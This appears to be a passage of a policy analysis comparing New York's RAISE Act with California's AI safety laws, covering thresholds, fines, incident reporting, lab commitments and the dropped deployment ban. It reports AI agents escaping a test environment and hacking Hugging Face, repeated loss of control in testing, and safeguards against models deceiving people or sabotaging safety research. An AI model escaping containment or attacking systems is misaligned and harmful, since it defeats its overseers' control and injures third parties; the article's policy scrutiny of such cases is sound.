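| Coverage | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million, or of costly fine-tuned versions | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; main duties above $500 million in revenue | Developers that have spent over $100 million on frontier models, including distilled models above $5 million | Same as SB 53 |
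| Harm threshold | Mass casualties or $500 million | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | Same as SB 53 |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general; Office of Emergency Services receives reports | Attorney general | Attorney general; Financial Services office receives reports and polices registration |
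| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30%, for violations that cause harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The 72-hour deadline achieves less than it appears to, because Hochul's text also changed what developers have to report. Under the June 2025 bill, developers had to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, if it clearly raised the risk of critical harm. Bores's example was China stealing the code. Under the amended law, as under SB 53, a theft counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". New York might therefore not learn of a stolen frontier model until somebody had used it to hurt people, which is too late for the deadline to help much.

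RAISE also has lower fines than SB 1047. SB 1047 limited fines to 10% and 30% of a model's cost. For a $100 million model, that comes to $10 million and $30 million, the same as the fixed caps in the June 2025 RAISE bill. For a $1 billion model, SB 1047's limits rise to $100 million and $300 million, while the RAISE caps don't change. The amended RAISE Act then cut its caps to $1 million and $3 million, and it lets the attorney general seek fines only from large developers. A smaller company with a frontier model must still report incidents and publish basic facts about the model, but the law sets no fine if it doesn't.

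Some of the provisions New York took from California are stricter than Bores's version. The casualty threshold is lower, and the harms now include those from a model that evades its developer's control. The changes on internal use are more mixed. Bores thought more of the risk was coming from models that companies use in-house, and the June 2025 bill counted such use as deployment, so the deployment ban applied to it. The amended law doesn't restrict internal use, but it requires large developers to send the state a summary of how they assess the risks of that use, normally every three months, which the June 2025 bill didn't.

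### The 10^26 problem

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act exclude any model trained with 10^26 operations or fewer, however capable it is. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings, as they appear in AGORA's copy of SB 53, that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law.

Large developers could also have models that the law doesn't cover. A company with enough revenue becomes a large developer by training a single model above the threshold, but the duties apply model by model. If it then trains an equally capable model more efficiently and stays below the threshold, the law doesn't require a safety plan that covers that model, a risk assessment when the company releases it, or a report if it escapes control and somebody dies. California at least encourages developers to report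 incidents with smaller models, but New York left that sentence out of its law.

Outsiders also can't easily tell which models are covered, because developers don't have to publish how many operations they used. The March 2025 bill would have helped a little by requiring developers to report their total computing costs to the attorney general every year.

Newsom's complaint that size is a poor guide to danger applies here too. The June 2025 bill would have had the same problem, except with models distilled from a larger one at a cost of more than $5 million. SB 1047 addressed the problem by requiring a state agency to update the threshold by January 2027 and every year after that. The Board of Frontier Models, which Bores left out, would have had to approve each change.

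### The law in practice

The amended law still gives New York a new regulator, an office in the Department of Financial Services. The department also enforces the state's cybersecurity rules for banks, which have their own 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, so it has relevant experience, though not with frontier models. The office receives safety incident reports and charges large developers for its running costs. It can adopt rules, including further reporting requirements. It can also recommend changes to the law, including the threshold, but its first annual report isn't due until January 2028.

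Registration began in November 2026, ahead of the law's start on 1 January. A large developer must file a statement naming its main owners and its contacts, and renew it every two years. The requirement is strong on paper, because a company may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement. But the specific penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any fees owed. The attorney general, whose office has its own AI unit, remains responsible for lawsuits over the main duties.

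In September 2026 Hochul suggested a "kill switch" for AI, nine months after she negotiated the removal of RAISE's ban on releasing unsafe models. SB 1047's shutdown clause would be an obvious starting point. It would have required developers to state in advance when they would shut a model down, and to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. It would not have covered copies that other people had already downloaded.

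## Does RAISE ask only for what leading labs already say they do?

Bores told The Cognitive Revolution in May 2025 that the safety measures in his bill were largely "in line with commitments" companies had made during the Biden administration. He said many companies were already doing what the bill required, or something close to its spirit. He called the bill a floor, and said the state would mostly let companies "grade their own homework", since each would write its own safety plan. He added in PoliticsNY's *Inside Government* that the companies themselves had warned that their systems could help produce bioweapons, and had called for regulation.

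Leading labs can hardly call RAISE's duties onerous if they have already accepted them, but this argument works only if what the labs have promised matches what RAISE requires.

### What the labs had promised

In July 2023 seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to voluntary commitments with the White House, and others joined later. The companies promised to have people inside and outside the company test their models for dangers before release, to protect unreleased model weights, and to share information about risks with governments and each other.

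At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety plans for severe risks. Each would define the level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI followed in July 2025. Signing it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

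| Duty in the June 2025 bill | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | EU code, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write and publish a safety plan | Publish reports on new models, but no plan | Yes | Send a plan to the regulator; publish a summary where necessary |
| Follow the plan | No plan to follow | Yes | Yes |
| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Share information on risks, with no deadline | Work towards sharing information, with no deadline | Report within two to 15 days, depending on the incident |
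| Withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk | No | Yes, by the company's own limits | Yes, if the risk is not acceptable |

Bores's claim fits the Seoul commitments fairly well but the White House list rather badly. He also said that the voluntary commitments included third-party audits. The White House signatories had promised outside testing of their models, but the March 2025 text required companies to hire an auditor to check whether they obeyed the law.

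Some developers had promised less than others. xAI signed the Seoul commitments but not the White House ones, Meta refused to sign the EU code, and DeepSeek made none of these promises. The law would impose new obligations on a company like DeepSeek if it grew large enough to be covered.

### The argument from Europe

Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and many smaller companies signed the EU code in the summer of 2025. Opponents had told Bores and his Senate co-sponsor that safeguards like RAISE's were bad for business or impossible for developers to follow. In a joint statement on 21 August, *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores* (Gounardes, 2025), the two legislators said the signatures made clear that this "was always a lie".

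A developer that assesses catastrophic risks for the EU can send much of the same work to New York, which is a good answer to anyone who said compliance was impossible. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about business, because companies often accept costly rules to stay in a large market. The statement called signing the code voluntary, but the AI Act's duties bind a developer whether or not it signs.

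The argument also makes RAISE look less necessary. If a lab already does most of this work for Europe, RAISE mainly gives New York a published plan, its own incident reports and the power to sue.

### Did the labs keep their promises?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) used a rubric to score companies on their publicly disclosed actions. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Apple's score matters little here, since it isn't one of the frontier labs Bores was worried about. The method also can't distinguish a company that did nothing from one that did the work but didn't disclose it, partly because the commitments were often vague and included no way to monitor compliance. The Future of Life Institute's index of safety testing is consistent with these results.

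In November 2025 Bores wrote that the companies "have failed to meet voluntary commitments". Six months earlier he had offered those commitments as proof that his bill was easy to follow. Both statements can be true, but the later one weakens the earlier one, because the more commitments the labs have broken, the more work the law would require of them.

SB 53 made safety plans legally binding in California in January 2026. Within weeks, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, publicly accused OpenAI of violating its plan when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the plan's "high" cybersecurity category. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the group said OpenAI had skipped safeguards that the plan required at that level, which were meant to stop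 a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research.

OpenAI replied that the plan required them only if the model could also work by itself for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It admitted that the plan's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for this ability. So OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it, and chose how to test whether it applied. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

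In a more serious case in July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs for weeks. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

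Even so, California said the hack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. New York copied California's definition of a safety incident, so the amended law probably wouldn't have required a report either. The June 2025 bill might have, because it counted a model acting without a user's request as an incident if the event gave evidence of a higher risk of critical harm.

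Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The first page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and doesn't mention SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). OpenAI answered that he was singling it out for a problem every major lab has identified. Bonta also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively. If Bonta is right, a lab that scored 83% for keeping its promises still withheld the information the state most needed.

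### The deployment ban

Publishing a plan, following it and reporting incidents mostly require openness and consistency. The June 2025 bill went further by also prohibiting large developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm".

In law, a risk is roughly "unreasonable" if a sensible person in the same position wouldn't take it, given how likely and how bad the harm is and how burdensome it would be to prevent. Bores tended to describe the ban more narrowly. In his op-ed, he wrote that companies must not release models "their own tests find" too dangerous. The bill didn't limit the ban to dangers found by a developer's own tests, so a developer whose tests missed an obvious danger could also have broken the rule.

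Bores compared the labs that the ban targets to cigarette companies that knew smoking caused cancer and denied it, and to oil companies that did the same with climate change. He argued that a lab should have to act if its own tests show that a model could cause mass deaths. The comparison works well for concealment but is less helpful for deciding when to withhold a model, because tobacco companies had evidence about people who already smoked, while a lab has to forecast harm that has not yet happened.

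Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, showed with an example how awkward the forecast can be. If a model has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a pandemic that kills 10 million people, the expected toll is 100 deaths, which is the bill's threshold for critical harm. Nobody can test a model well enough to rule out odds that small. The bill did not tell developers to calculate expected deaths, or say how small a chance of disaster was small enough.

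Much of *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act* (Frazier, 2025), a critique written for the legal site Lawfare, concerns this problem. Frazier asked how a lab could establish in advance that a model was safe enough, when models behave unpredictably and experts disagree about which precautions work. He expected companies to respond with ever-longer test reports, which he called "accountability theatre". In his view, state judges with little training in AI would have to decide what was reasonable, and later courts might feel bound by their mistakes. He also thought an understaffed attorney general might pursue the smaller labs and avoid the ones with the best lawyers.

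Bores had answered a similar point from Labenz a few weeks earlier. He said that law often relies on what a reasonable person would do because a rule that lists exact precautions would soon be out of date. Roughly as many people had asked him for more detail as for less, which he took as a sign that the balance was about right.

He is correct that the standard is old and common, and New York's data security rules already rely on it. But courts usually apply it after an accident, when they can see what happened and ask whether a sensible precaution would have prevented it. Frazier's argument is stronger on this point. The federal regulation he prefers wouldn't solve the problem, though, because Congress would also lack agreed tests. If nobody can yet say what safe enough means, a legislature can set a general standard, wait, or leave the decision to the companies.

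The Seoul signatories had chosen the last of these. They promised to withhold a model that crossed limits they would set themselves, and no court could have ruled that those limits were too generous. The ban resembled that promise, but it allowed a court to make such a ruling, which moved the final decision from the company to a judge. Bores's claim that the bill asked for little new was least accurate about the ban, which was also the part of the bill that could have stopped a dangerous release.

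Hochul got the ban removed in negotiations in December 2025. She had complained generally that the original bill was not specific enough, and that complaint fits this clause better than any other. Removing the ban made Bores's claim more accurate, because the amended law mostly requires a large developer to write and publish its own plan, follow it, and report a narrow set of disasters.

### What a law adds

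*Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) quotes Bores as writing that RAISE would "not require many changes" at most AI companies. The bill's purpose was to make sure that none of them had an economic incentive to cut corners or abandon its plan. A company would write its plan when it is not under competitive pressure, and the state would hold it to that plan even when a rival is about to launch.

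The amended law only partly holds developers to their safety plans, because a developer may still rewrite its plan as long as it publishes any material change and its reasons within 30 days. It could delete a promise to withhold dangerous models and release one a month later. Having to disclose the change would matter to customers, journalists and its own staff, but the law wouldn't stop it. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said much the same of SB 53, which he said requires developers to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

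Bonta is suing to hold OpenAI to its public assurances under much older laws. If he wins, states may not need a frontier AI law to punish a lab for misleading people about its safety work, but they would still need one to make a lab publish a safety plan. Enforcing a duty to follow that plan is also easier than winning a nuisance claim, because the state only has to show that the lab broke its own rules.

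*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends SB 53 on different grounds, as a way to gather evidence. Companies choose and disclose their own methods, and officials check the results, so that legislators know more when they write the next law. The report also recommends that California strengthen outside evaluation and make sure it learns enough about serious incidents. The Hugging Face case suggests that better incident reporting is urgent, and New York has the same gap.

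Rinehart, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, objects that RAISE regulates the wrong thing. He thinks the danger lies in access to the materials for a weapon, since safety training does little to stop a determined attacker from misusing a model. Controls on materials are worth having, but they don't help with a model that commits crimes by itself, which was half of what the June 2025 bill covered. He adds that the best protections are now filters and monitoring outside the model. RAISE would let a developer include those in its safety plan.

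Rinehart's estimate of the burden helps Bores more than it hurts him. He asked several language models to read the bill and estimate how many hours compliance would take. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. The method is shaky, and the version of the bill he was criticising still included audits. But even at $200 an hour, the highest first-year estimate comes to about $560,000, for companies that had each spent over $100 million on training.

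The fines are small for companies of this size too. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The June 2025 bill's maximum penalty for a repeat violation, $30 million, is about 0.18% of that, or roughly four hours of revenue. The amended law's maximum of $3 million is about 0.018%, or roughly 23 minutes. Fines for several violations could add up to more, and a lawsuit brings bad publicity and legal costs. Still, Frazier's warning that a rich lab might treat a $10 million fine as a cost of doing business applies more strongly to the amended law.

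Bores partly conceded the point before the bill passed. He told Labenz that companies would decide how to handle large risks to society independently of a bill with eight-figure fines. He also didn't expect the bill to change how developers released open models, because no company wants to cause 100 deaths. This suggests that the law would burden companies little, but also that it would do less to deter a company tempted to take such a risk.

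### What the companies said

Anthropic took no official position on the June 2025 bill. Co-founder Jack Clark worried publicly that it was too broad and could hurt smaller companies, although the bill exempted any company that had spent $100 million or less on training frontier models. Anjney Midha, then a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, was harsher, calling RAISE a stupid state bill that would hold America back while its adversaries raced ahead. Venture capital firms and trade groups were still lobbying against it that autumn, though Bores told Tech Brew that some venture firms supported it.

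After Hochul weakened the bill, OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for it. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of external affairs, said that the New York and California laws "should inspire Congress to build on them". OpenAI's support for the law is separate from its president's donations to the super PAC that campaigned against Bores. Andreessen Horowitz's political spending, by contrast, was consistent with its partner's public comments.

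The companies' support is decent evidence that the amended law places little burden on them. They may also want rules that their competitors have to follow. In August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. That is more than New York's law requires. One expert told Fortune (2026) that the change might help prevent a catastrophe and also protect OpenAI's lead by making it harder for rivals to compete.
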